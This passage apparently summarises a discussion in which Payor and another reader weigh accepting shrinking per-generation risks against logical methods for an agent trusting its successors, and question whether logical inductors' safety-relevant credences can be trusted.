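Another reader suggested accepting a small risk at each generation, provided that the risks shrink quickly enough to keep their total small. Payor agreed that a realistic agent might need such a condition, but thought that logic could also achieve anything probabilities could here, once the missing pieces were found. He asked why anyone should trust the probabilities on the questions that matter for safety. Logical inductors were the best answer he knew of, but their guarantees allow any finite number of bad credences, and those about safety could be among them.
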